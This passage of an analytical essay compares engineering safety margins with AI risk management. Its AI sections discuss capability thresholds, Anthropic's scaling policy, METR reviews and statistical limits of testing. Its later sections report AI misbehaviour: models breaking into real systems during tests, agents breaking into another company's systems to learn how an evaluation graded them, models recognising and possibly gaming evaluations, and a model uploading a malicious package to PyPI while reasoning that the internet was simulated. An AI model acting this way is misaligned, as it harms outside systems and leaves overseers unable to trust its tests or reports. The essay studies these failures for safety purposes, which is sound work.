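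Choosing a row takes a good deal of judgement. As printed, the conditions for Atlas differ from those for a ratio of 4 mainly in the words "at least moderate" instead of "significant" time pressure, yet the total is three times the known risk for Atlas and five times for a ratio of 4. Delta gets a ratio of about 1, which makes its total risk about twice its known risk, although Benjamin and colleagues found that the two were about the same. The ratios are also typical values rather than upper limits, so a project that matches the description of the early Shuttle could have more missing risk than the Shuttle did.

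Benjamin and colleagues chose a ratio over a fixed amount because they expect known and missing risks to fall together. After Columbia, for example, astronauts began photographing the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for foam damage, which also protected them against damage from micrometeoroids. After Three Mile Island, engineers redesigned the control room so that operators could understand what was happening in many kinds of accident. Benjamin and colleagues accept that a repair aimed narrowly at one scenario would not have this wider effect.

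This assumption matters a great deal if designers add strength to create the margin, because extra steel may do nothing about the missing scenarios. Suppose a rod's calculated failure probability is 1 in 100 and the ratio of 4 applies, so the missing scenarios add 4 in 100 and the total is 1 in 20. If thicker steel cuts the calculated probability to 1 in 500, applying the same ratio gives a total of 1 in 100. But if the missing scenarios still add 4 in 100, the total falls only to about 1 in 24.

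### When a track record can set a margin

Both Shuttle accidents came from underappreciated risks. As Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge, NASA knew before Challenger that the O-rings could fail in the cold, and before Columbia that foam from the tank could damage the orbiter. NASA underestimated both dangers, partly because earlier flights had succeeded. Benjamin and colleagues think few unknown risks remained by the first flight, since the Shuttle's design drew heavily on older rockets and its new features had been tested extensively. The ratio of 5 therefore measures how badly NASA misjudged dangers it had already identified.

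Reactor accidents provide better examples of scenarios missing from risk analyses. The 1975 study had left out the inadequate instruments that misled the operators at Three Mile Island, and the operators' errors at Chernobyl were beyond the scope of the risk analyses of the time. But two accidents are a weak basis for choosing a general multiplier to cover the unknown.

A multiplier from past systems also requires that the new system resemble them, and its size depends heavily on which systems the analyst picks. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely (2018) counted only American launches since 1980 by developers with at least five earlier successes, and they treated major modifications of existing rockets as new vehicles. Of 151 first and second flights, 15 failed, or about 10%, compared with 28% in the older and broader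 record. For a hypothetical rocket with five liquid-fuel engines and two solid motors, they combined the early records of each type of part and estimated a 13% chance of failure. They warned that new technology may fail in ways that no earlier rocket has.

Some evidence suggests that surprises carry over between quite different machines. Williams and colleagues reviewed more than fifty failures and serious incidents involving launchers, spacecraft and other large systems. They found that human errors dominated and that the underlying causes of those errors did not depend on the type of system. In 1999, for instance, a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit because someone entered a wrong number in the flight software, several checks missed it, and staff at the launch site did not follow up when they noticed something odd. The findings support the attention that NASA's guidelines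 give to management and time pressure. They support the exact ratios less strongly, because the review relied on expert judgement to identify the causes and covered only cases where something had gone wrong.

People must also be able to see the failures and survive them. An uncrewed rocket that explodes is an expensive loss, but everyone knows it failed, and the engineers can usually build another. If a fault does no visible damage, the flight may be recorded as a success, as happened with the early O-ring erosion. If even one failure would be intolerable, engineers cannot wait for ten to estimate the failure rate.

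Finally, somebody has to repair the cause each time without adding new ones. The halving every 40 flights describes organisations that did this. Flights alone do not produce this halving, as the Shuttle's first 25 show, and the trouble with the foam shows that a later change can undo earlier progress.

Benjamin and colleagues add that their ratios do not apply if the known risk comes from a limited study that deliberately left out important dangers. Otherwise, a less complete analysis would make a system look safer. If the analysts of the new spacecraft ignored half of the known risk, they would start from 1 in 1,000, multiply by five and report 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 100.

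### Treating a risk model as evidence

An analyst who multiplies by five ignores anything else she knows about the total risk. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, propose to combine the risk model's result with other evidence. Let K be the probability of failure from known causes, U the probability from unknown causes, and T the total. If the two kinds of cause are independent,

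T = K + U − KU,

where the last term avoids counting a failure twice when both kinds of cause are present. They call the fraction K/T the completeness of the analysis. A margin ratio of 4 corresponds to a completeness of one-fifth, and a ratio of 2 to one-third.

The analyst starts with a prior, her belief about the total risk before she sees the model's result. In the example, the prior has a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the risk model gives 10%. The example uses an average completeness of 0.3, which Everett and Dezfuli describe as roughly in line with NASA's guidelines for systems like the Shuttle.

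If an analyst thinks her model captures only 30% of the risk, a result of 10% implies a total of about 33%, so her estimate rises slightly, from 30% to 32%. Taking the model at face value would instead lower her estimate towards 10%. If she had thought the model captured 80% of the risk, the same result would have implied a total of 12.5%, and her estimate would have fallen.

This method also lowers the estimated risk after successful flights, which have almost no effect on a standard risk model. The prior in the example carries the same weight as six failures in 20 flights. If the system then flew 20 times without failing, updating that prior on the flights alone would lower the estimated failure rate to six in 40, or 15%. Such successes are evidence only about the system that flew and the conditions it flew in. Benjamin and colleagues cite an argument by Starbuck and Milliken that 24 successful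 flights made NASA confident enough to keep fine-tuning the Shuttle until it broke.

Everett and Dezfuli do not think that the need for a prior is a serious obstacle. The best launchers have historically failed about once in 200 flights, so an analyst has grounds to doubt that a new one will fail less than once in 500. They argue that someone with no belief about the total risk would have no reason to suspect unknown causes. That does not seem to follow. An engineer may suspect that a new alloy has some unrecorded weakness just because new materials sometimes do. This doubt is Knightian, meaning that the engineer cannot give it a probability, so there is no prior to use in Bayes' theorem.

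They have a good reply to the complaint that their method demands too much data. A standard risk assessment also assumes a figure for completeness, 100%, which is the most optimistic possible. They would rather start from a prior that favours no particular value and update it with expert opinion, the history of similar systems and any other available evidence. But an analyst who rejects 100% still has to choose another figure, and the estimated total risk is ten times higher if she chooses 5% rather than 50%.

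### NASA's current guidance

The *NASA Risk Management Handbook* (Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues, 2024) recommends a margin for unknown and underappreciated risk throughout the agency, as guidance rather than a binding rule. Benjamin and Everett co-wrote the handbook, so it is not independent support for the earlier study. The handbook calls a risk estimate that covers only identified scenarios "systematically non-conservative", because it leaves out part of the risk and adds nothing to make up for it. In one example, simulations give a 1 in 100 chance of losing the crew on a very complex mission with new technology. The missing risk may be as much as four times as large, which would bring the total to 1 in 20.

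Dezfuli and colleagues apply the same reasoning to budgets. If the known risks point to a cost of $2 billion, but projects with similar complexity, novelty and time pressure have cost $3 billion, the margin is $1 billion. To choose a margin, analysts look for "leading indicators", such as schedule pressure or poor management, that went with trouble in the past. Dezfuli and colleagues admit that the data behind such correlations can be widely scattered. In one illustration, they suppose that the total risk is five times the known risk for a project that puts safety first and has inclusive management, while the 2016 guidelines give three times for the same conditions.

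Dezfuli and colleagues also warn that when analysts include epistemic uncertainty in a risk calculation, they usually consider only the known risk. The weapons laboratories similarly concentrated on the inputs to their codes rather than on what the codes left out.

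## Which properties of an AI system can carry a margin?

To give her steel rod a margin, the engineer needed a quantity she could measure (the pull on the rod), a limit on that quantity (the force that breaks it), and a known link between crossing the limit and harm. NASA's "safety factor of three" for the shuttle's O-rings had a quantity and a limit but no reliable link to harm, because a cold ring could fail without eroding.

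A trained AI model has no obvious equivalent of the pull on a rod. Developers and regulators have mostly settled on capability, which is what a model can do when someone elicits its best performance, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. They could also try to put a margin on how often the model misbehaves, or on its goals, meaning the outcomes its behaviour tends to produce across situations, including untested ones.

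### Capability as a load

A model's capability is part of the demand, like the load on the rod, even though the word resembles "capacity". The capacity is the level of capability that safeguards and the outside world can cope with.

The European Union's guidance includes a margin of this kind. Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) asks each company to define measurable "tiers" for the main risks in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. Including the model's propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways) is optional.

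Under Measure 4.1 of the code, the company must then include a "safety margin" when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to take account of uncertainty from three sources, all of which have counterparts in the steel rod:

- The model may become more capable after the assessment, for instance because users find better ways to work with it. The load grows.
- The tests may have failed to draw out everything the model can do, which specialists call under-elicitation. The engineer underestimated the load.
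- People may get round the safeguards or switch them off. The rod is weaker than she thought.

Under the code, a company should use a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk" and describe it in the report it sends to the EU's AI Office. The code doesn't specify a numerical size for the margin.

A safety factor is easy to calculate from invented numbers. Suppose a company expects capability to rise by 50% after the assessment, thinks the true capability could be 30% above its test results, and fears that its safeguards can handle only three-quarters of what it assumed. It needs a safety factor of 1.5 × 1.3/0.75, or 2.6, so the model should score no more than 38% of the dangerous level.

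But this calculation needs a scale on which "50% more capable" means something. Force is measured on such a scale, while test scores usually aren't, because a model that answers 80% of the questions is not twice as capable as one that answers 40%. The length of a project that a model can finish on its own is a better candidate, since it has a zero and a unit. However, the code also lets companies express their estimates of risk in words such as "moderate" and "critical", which can't be used to calculate a ratio.

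Measurement can also fail at the top of the scale. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on what the model could do. The tasks were too easy to provide one. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based on other evidence, including past trends and information from Anthropic. An engineer has a similar problem when her testing machine reaches its limit of 40 kilonewtons and the rod hasn't broken, although a high reading is good news for her.

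The limits are also less settled than the breaking strength of steel. In 2024 Anthropic decided that the ability of models to copy themselves and survive without human help, at the level it had first chosen as a threshold, did not require stronger safeguards. Reaching that threshold would instead lead to further tests. This was probably sensible, but it means a model's distance from a threshold can change while the model stays the same.

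Even so, capability comes closest to meeting the three requirements. People can test for it, though imperfectly. They can also describe a level that would be dangerous and usually explain how the harm would come about. If a model cannot help anyone make a weapon, that remains true whatever its users want.

### From a sixfold buffer to a strong argument

The early frameworks of AI developers measured the margin in "effective compute", the amount of computation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in the efficiency of the methods. If a developer uses three times as much computation and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold.

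In its first policy, of September 2023, Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute and to leave a sixfold buffer below the dangerous level. A model that only just passed one test would need six times as much effective compute to reach that level, so after a fourfold increase, when the next test came, it would still be a factor of 1.5 below it. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model).

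Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a precise buffer was still an aspiration, but the science of evaluation was not mature enough for anyone to predict confidently how large it should be. The policy instead required an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from the thresholds. Anthropic kept the fourfold interval for full assessments, but allowed six months of other improvements between them instead of three.

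There was good reason to distrust the old sixfold buffer in effective compute, because it was a margin on the compute used to train a model and the danger depends on the model's capabilities. Such a buffer works if capability rises smoothly with compute. If an ability appears abruptly, the whole jump may fall within a factor of six. Anthropic still lists the possibility of sudden change with scale among the limitations of its risk assessments.

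A fixed buffer also lasts for less time when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months. If each year instead brought two years' growth, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year and the buffer would last about five months. These rates come from a worked example in Anthropic's policy and are not forecasts, but five months is within the three to six months that the policy allows between risk reports.

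The version of the policy in force since July 2026, which Anthropic still listed as its latest in early December, contains no numerical buffer. It sets out capability thresholds and, once a model reaches one, calls for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. One threshold does include a number. Anthropic counts AI research as dangerously automated if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double its earlier pace and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

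This threshold is a rare case where the size of the margin can be calculated. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the doubling had not happened, though SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) notes that the company was less confident than before. METR then worked from figures in the unpublished version of the report. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, one of Anthropic's indicators implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. The safety factor was then 2/1.97, or about 1.015. A 2% error would exceed that margin, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely.

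METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that July's models had already crossed the threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. These findings are compatible because METR treats the threshold as an early warning. The margin that matters is therefore the distance between the threshold and the harm, and neither organisation has a figure for it.

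A margin also protects people only if somebody stops when it is used up. Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and promises to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead. Anthropic's reason is that the world may end up less safe if careful developers stop and careless ones carry on. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that the company had abandoned its commitment to stop, and chief executive Dario Amodei's reply that it needed the flexibility.

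Anthropic can still choose to stop, and has partly done so. On 30 November 2026 it announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause reduces the risk from outside users but does less to reduce the risk that a model's own goals are harmful. Anthropic expects in its policy that this second risk will arise first inside AI companies, where models help to train and test their successors.

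### Why goals fit badly

Suppose one model flatters its users although its developers wanted it to be honest, and another is honest but deletes files without asking. It is hard to say which has strayed further from its intended goals, because there is no agreed unit for measuring that distance, and without one nobody can set a limit. It is also unclear how that distance relates to harm, since specialists disagree about whether a small error in a model's goals would do only small harm.

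Developers therefore describe goals in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe and pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is "very unlikely" in its models. (A model is misaligned if its goals differ from those its developers intended.) Anthropic draws on its experience with earlier models, what it learned from training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. These are reasonable kinds of evidence. But the report calls it only "somewhat unlikely" that the particular training processes had produced such misalignment, and a reader cannot calculate the difference in safety between "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely".

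The same difficulty arises when the evidence changes. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk that a model with access to an organisation's systems would tamper with them as "very low". It raised the rating to "low" after several of its models broke into real computer systems during tests, SiliconANGLE reports. Anthropic could only change the word, whereas the engineer, if the force on the rod had turned out larger than expected, could have subtracted the excess from her margin and seen what remained.

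### An assurance that rests on weakness

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. But they based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, and much less on safeguards or on the training meant to give the models good goals.

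METR's reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto it, though METR states that Anthropic removed nothing and that the conclusions did not change.

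In METR's view, then, people were fairly safe from these models in July because the models were not yet able to do catastrophic harm. This is a reasonable kind of assurance, but it provides almost no information about the models' intentions, and it weakens as they become more capable.

We can see how by splitting the risk in two, as Ord and colleagues did for unsound models. If we consider only harm that a model pursues because of its goals,

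P(catastrophe) = P(harmful goals) × P(the model succeeds, given harmful goals).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that nobody can narrow down the chance that a model has harmful goals further than between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. While the model is weak, its chance of achieving such goals might be 1 in 10,000. The overall risk is then between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000, and most people could accept either. If a later model would succeed half the time, the risk is between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20. Whether that is tolerable depends on where in the original range the chance of harmful goals falls, which hardly mattered for the weak model, even though no one has learned anything bad about the model's goals since.

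The two factors may also depend on each other. A model with harmful goals might have a reason to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, so the tests would understate its capability in the case where it matters. Similarly, cold weather both weakens the cable and makes it pull harder. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. If they can, a margin on capability already relies on an assumption about goals.

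Anthropic expects the argument to change as models improve. Its policy allows a developer to rely heavily on limited capability while the risk is "merely plausible". Later, the argument would also need monitoring, restrictions on what models can access inside the company, and evidence that the models lack the tendency to deceive or sabotage. Once AI research is largely automated, the developer should make a strong argument that its models have not acquired dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. By then, AI systems may have produced much of the evidence for that argument. If METR is right that July's models had plausibly crossed the automation threshold, this stage may have begun.

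### Achiam, Byrnes and the missing specification

Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2021 that the AI field would "get there" if it adopted the best practices of other engineering professions, and that rejecting them wholesale was an exceptionally foolish mistake. In 2022 he asked for a specification, hundreds of pages long, that would describe how a model should behave in each area of application and how much error is acceptable. An acceptable error is a limit, which is one of the things a margin on behaviour would need.

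Steven Byrnes, in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, argues that engineers can't begin with the margin. Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, spent about six years at a firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor package for a spacecraft that flew into the sun's corona. By his account, they knew exactly what each device should do and in what conditions. They used models that predicted the device's performance from the tolerances of its components to work out what margins, spare parts and inspections it needed. They then collected large amounts of test data and compared it with the models to find out what the models had missed.

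The sensor package worked in the corona the first time, although nobody could rehearse that on Earth. Byrnes doubts that anyone could do the same for AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do almost any intellectual work that people can). His example is an AGI that founds and runs an innovative company, as Jeff Bezos did. A bridge designer can specify how far the deck may sway under a given load and wind, but nobody in 1994 could have specified what Bezos should do on a given day in 2004. An AGI that needed such instructions would be of little use.

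Byrnes argues that it is not enough for the specification to list what the AGI must not do, because a machine that follows the letter of the list will find the loopholes, however long the list is. If the machine follows the spirit instead, the single entry "Don't do bad things" would do as well as 300 pages. Either way, no one has the deep understanding needed to show in advance that it will comply.

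Byrnes is right about modern engineering, but margins are older than the models he describes, as Roebling's cables show, so a margin doesn't strictly require a good theory. Roebling understood the quantity he was designing for, the steady pull on a cable, and had many earlier structures that bore loads in much the same way. An AGI would resemble its predecessors less closely, and experience with running chatbots may transfer to it as poorly as experience with open trusses transferred to the solid girders at Tacoma.

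The two men disagree less than their tone suggests. Byrnes thinks the practices of high-reliability engineering are the bare minimum for a system that has to work the first time, and he hopes somebody will find a way to apply them. He expects the specification would then describe an AGI's motivation or disposition rather than its actions, and he admits he doesn't know how to write it. Developers do write long specifications for the models they sell, as one commenter on his essay points out, and the EU's code requires companies to supply one that sets out the principles a model should follow, how it should rank them, and which topics it should refuse. Such a specification is useful, but it doesn't include a limit on how far the model can safely depart from it.

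### Rates of misbehaviour

Another commenter thought that Byrnes was aiming too high. Car makers can't solve every problem that cars cause in society, but they can make the brakes reliable. In the same way, developers might make sure that a model resists a certain kind of attack 99.99% of the time. A failure rate on a narrow task is measurable, and someone can set a limit on it. If the task is narrow enough, the link to harm is known as well. A rate can therefore carry a margin. If a hospital can tolerate one wrong dose in 10,000 and a model makes one in 50,000 on the same kind of prescription, the safety factor is 5. (How many tests it takes to establish such a rate is a separate question.)

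Byrnes accepts that models can be made this reliable in a specific situation. His objection is distribution shift, a systematic difference between the situations where people test a system and those where they use it. A car that works 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track may fail most of the time in cold rain. He points out that despite years of work, no one has built a language model that users cannot "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring its restrictions.

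The break-ins by Anthropic's models show how much a rate depends on which situations one counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which a model might have reached the internet. That search found three incidents, or 1 in 47,000. After finding a fourth that the first search had missed, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. That makes 4 in 481 million, or about 1 in 120 million.

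The second rate is more than 2,500 times lower than the first, though both describe much the same behaviour. Neither would be a sound basis for a margin. All four incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the real internet. To predict the next incident, Anthropic would need the rate among runs with that mistake, or with some other mistake that no one has made yet. A failure rate depends on both the model and the situations in which it is used. If the hospital starts to treat children, it can't rely on its factor of 5 until somebody measures the rate again.

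### Many copies

Developers run thousands of copies of a model, which suggests another kind of protection. A third commenter on Byrnes's essay imagined a data centre in which 99.9% of the copies are aligned, or in which all of them are aligned 99.9% of the time. Keeping such a system safe would be like building reliable institutions out of unreliable people, and we know something about how to do that. For example, a developer could require three copies to approve any important action.

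If three copies of a model each wrongly approve a harmful action 1 time in 1,000, and their errors are independent, all three approve it 1 time in a billion. But the copies differ only in what each has been given to read, so whatever misleads one is likely to mislead the others. If only a tenth of the errors are shared by all the copies, all three approve the harmful action about 1 time in 10,000, which is 100,000 times as often as if their errors were independent. Almost all the benefit comes from the second copy, and even with a hundred copies the rate would still be about 1 in 10,000.

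The commenter's two versions of 99.9% differ in the same way as the two invented devices in the nuclear weapons review. If one copy in 1,000 is bad, a vote among copies will nearly always overrule it, but voting doesn't help if every copy fails in the same 0.1% of situations. On a narrow task, a developer could find out which version is closer to the truth by giving many copies the same cases and counting how often they fail together, though she would learn less about situations she hadn't thought to include.

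Copies of a model with a harmful goal could also recognise that they share it and cooperate, whereas two weak steel rods from a bad batch don't help each other to fail. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Whatever the explanation, having so many agents did not prevent the break-in.

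Redundancy works better when the parts differ. A human reviewer, or ordinary software that cuts off network access, will not share a model's goals and is unlikely to be misled by text that misleads the model. But these barriers can also fail. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the lack of internet access was supposed to be the barrier, but the people who set up the tests had left the connection open.

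## How far can testing bound what a trained model will do?

The hospital's safety factor of 5 depended on knowing that its model gets one prescription in 50,000 wrong. The obvious way to find such a rate is to give the model many prescriptions and count the errors. The count is often zero, which is good news but doesn't mean the rate is zero.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the model fails any one test, and suppose that the tests are independent. The model passes one test with probability 1 − p, and all N tests with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is large, a clean record would take remarkable luck. Statisticians commonly rule out any p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains satisfies

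(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/N.

By the rule of three, 10,000 tests without a failure give an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. If people use the model a million times a day, it could still fail up to 300 times a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer needs three million tests without a failure. A single failure among the 10,000 tests raises the bound to about 4.7 in 10,000.

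The hospital tolerates one wrong dose in 10,000, so it needs 30,000 tests without an error to show that a model is good enough. A model that only just meets the limit has a 5% chance of passing them all. A model with a safety factor of 5 has a 55% chance, and a 95% chance would require a factor of nearly 60. Allowing a few errors would make the test less likely to reject a good model, but the test would have to be longer. It therefore takes much less testing to show that a system meets a requirement if it does so by a wide margin.

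### A million years of testing

Engineers who write aircraft software met this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered systems whose allowed probability of failure is only 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion on a flight of one to ten hours. At 1 in a billion for a ten-hour flight, testing a single copy would take 1,141,550 years, on average, to produce the first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, it would still take 114 years.

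Such requirements are strict because aircraft fly for a great many hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one failure in 30 years.

Repairing each bug as it appears doesn't shorten the testing enough. Butler and Finelli took a program that failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 after the sixth. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them prevents fewer failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error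 only about once in 5,000 years of running.

They also give a simple rule. Someone who knows only that a program has run for a certain time without failing should give it an even chance of running that long again without failing. To give it even odds of running for a billion hours without failure, she must first watch it run that long without failure or already have good reason to trust it.

With a physical structure, some of that trust can come from a margin. The engineer could trust her rod to hold a tank of 25 kilonewtons because it had already held 30. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software normally has neither an identifiable stress of this kind nor the continuity that lets us infer success under a smaller load from success under a larger one. It fails on particular combinations of events. A program that sorts a million names correctly may still crash on an empty list. Similarly,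 a language model that passes very hard tests may still fail an easy one.

Littlewood and Strigini looked back after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found their basic message still valid. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests practical, but other doubts had become more important, such as whether a test could reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They also denied ever having set a fixed limit on what testing can establish, since that depends on the system and the evidence. Similarly, AI developers can run millions of conversations, so for moderately rare failures they need to worry less about the number of tests than about how well the tests represent real use.

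### What a clean record assumes

The rule of three applies only if the tests are a fair sample of the situations in which people will use the model, and the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

Suppose the tests leave out very long conversations, which make up 1% of real use, and the model fails in one of every ten of them. Its overall failure rate is then at least 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 failures a day at a million uses a day. That is more than three times the bound of 300 a day that 10,000 tests without a failure seemed to guarantee. Many of the tests may also be nearly the same. If the developer wrote 100 scenarios and reworded each of them 100 times, she may have learned little more than she would have from 100 tests, and the bound would be closer to 3 in 100.

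If both assumptions hold, the remaining uncertainty is about which prompts happen to turn up. The developer can treat this as aleatory and cover it with 3/N, but the formula doesn't cover her epistemic uncertainty about what the model does elsewhere. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) think most of the uncertainty about advanced AI is epistemic, partly because developers fit models to data instead of designing their internal logic. They doubt that observing a model in the laboratory can make anyone certain of how it will behave in other environments.

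A developer can reduce the first problem, the distribution shift that worries Byrnes, by sampling more widely. The second is harder to reduce because a model may respond to being tested.

### A harmful goal that tests may not reveal

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that her model has a harmful goal, and that such a goal would show in 1 test in 1,000. If the model has the goal, the chance of 1,000 clean tests is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it doesn't, clean tests are certain. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of a harmful goal after 1,000 clean tests is

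(0.05 × 0.37)/(0.05 × 0.37 + 0.95) ≈ 0.019,

or 1.9%. If the goal would never show in a test, clean tests are certain either way. The 0.37 becomes 1, and the chance stays at 5% however many tests she runs.

| How often a harmful goal would show in tests | After 1,000 clean tests | After 10,000 | After 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 0.0002% | practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.95% | 4.5% | 0.0002% |
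| Never | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Even chance of "1 in 1,000" or "never" | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The last row is the most realistic, because she won't know which kind of goal she is looking for. Ten thousand tests remove nearly all her doubt about goals that show up in testing, and she learns almost nothing from the next 990,000. The rule of three gives the same bound in every row, because it covers only how often the model fails in situations like the tests.

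A harmful goal could stay hidden because the tests never offer an opportunity to pursue it, such as access to a real bank. It could also stay hidden because the model recognises tests and behaves well in them. (Inferring a goal from behaviour has difficulties of its own, even when the behaviour is in plain view.)

### How often models recognise a test

Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest did best. The benchmark builds on an earlier study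 by Needham and colleagues, which reported scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models acting as agents.

These scores measure an ability, but they don't show whether a model considers the question when nobody raises it, or acts on the answer. To find out, developers usually search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Li and colleagues report that Anthropic found the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

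A fall in unprompted remarks about being tested is not necessarily reassuring, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) supports this point with the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Such remarks fell from 11.0% with Opus 4.5 to 2.3% with Opus 4.6, but the share of tests that the models identified when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%.

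Researchers can also use interpretability tools to examine a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could use this activity to separate test prompts from real ones better than chance in each of six models. This shows that the two groups of prompts affect a model differently, but not that the model recognised any particular prompt as a test. To check individual cases, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, without discussing this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict when the sign would appear, using three families of interpretability tools. None did so reliably, although the model relied on conspicuous cues, which should have made the task easier.

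The evidence on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. In some of the experiments that Donnelly and colleagues review, inserting or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly. In others, the same kind of change affected open models' answers slightly at most. When researchers altered a model's internal representation of being tested, the effect on safety varied in size and direction from model to model.

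Suppose, as a bad case, that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, so that only the unrecognised tests count as evidence. If it recognises 45.5% of 10,000 tests, 5,450 remain, and the bound rises modestly, from 3 to 5.5 in 10,000. If it recognises 99%, only 100 tests count and the bound is 3 in 100. If it recognises all of them, there is no bound. If it recognises mainly the tests of serious harm, the bound would be good for minor failures but poor for the serious ones, which matter most.

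### Mistaking the real world for a test

Models can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. In the most serious of the four incidents Anthropic assessed in September 2026, Claude Mythos 5 was trying to solve a hacking exercise. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet around it was simulated.

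In July, Anthropic had largely accepted this explanation, but by September it thought the model had reasoned in a biased way. Its researchers showed each tool result the model had received to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1%.

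The researchers also replayed the transcript with stronger signs that the target was real. At the point where the model was about to commit to the upload, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. It abandoned the route completely only when a line in the output stated outright that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

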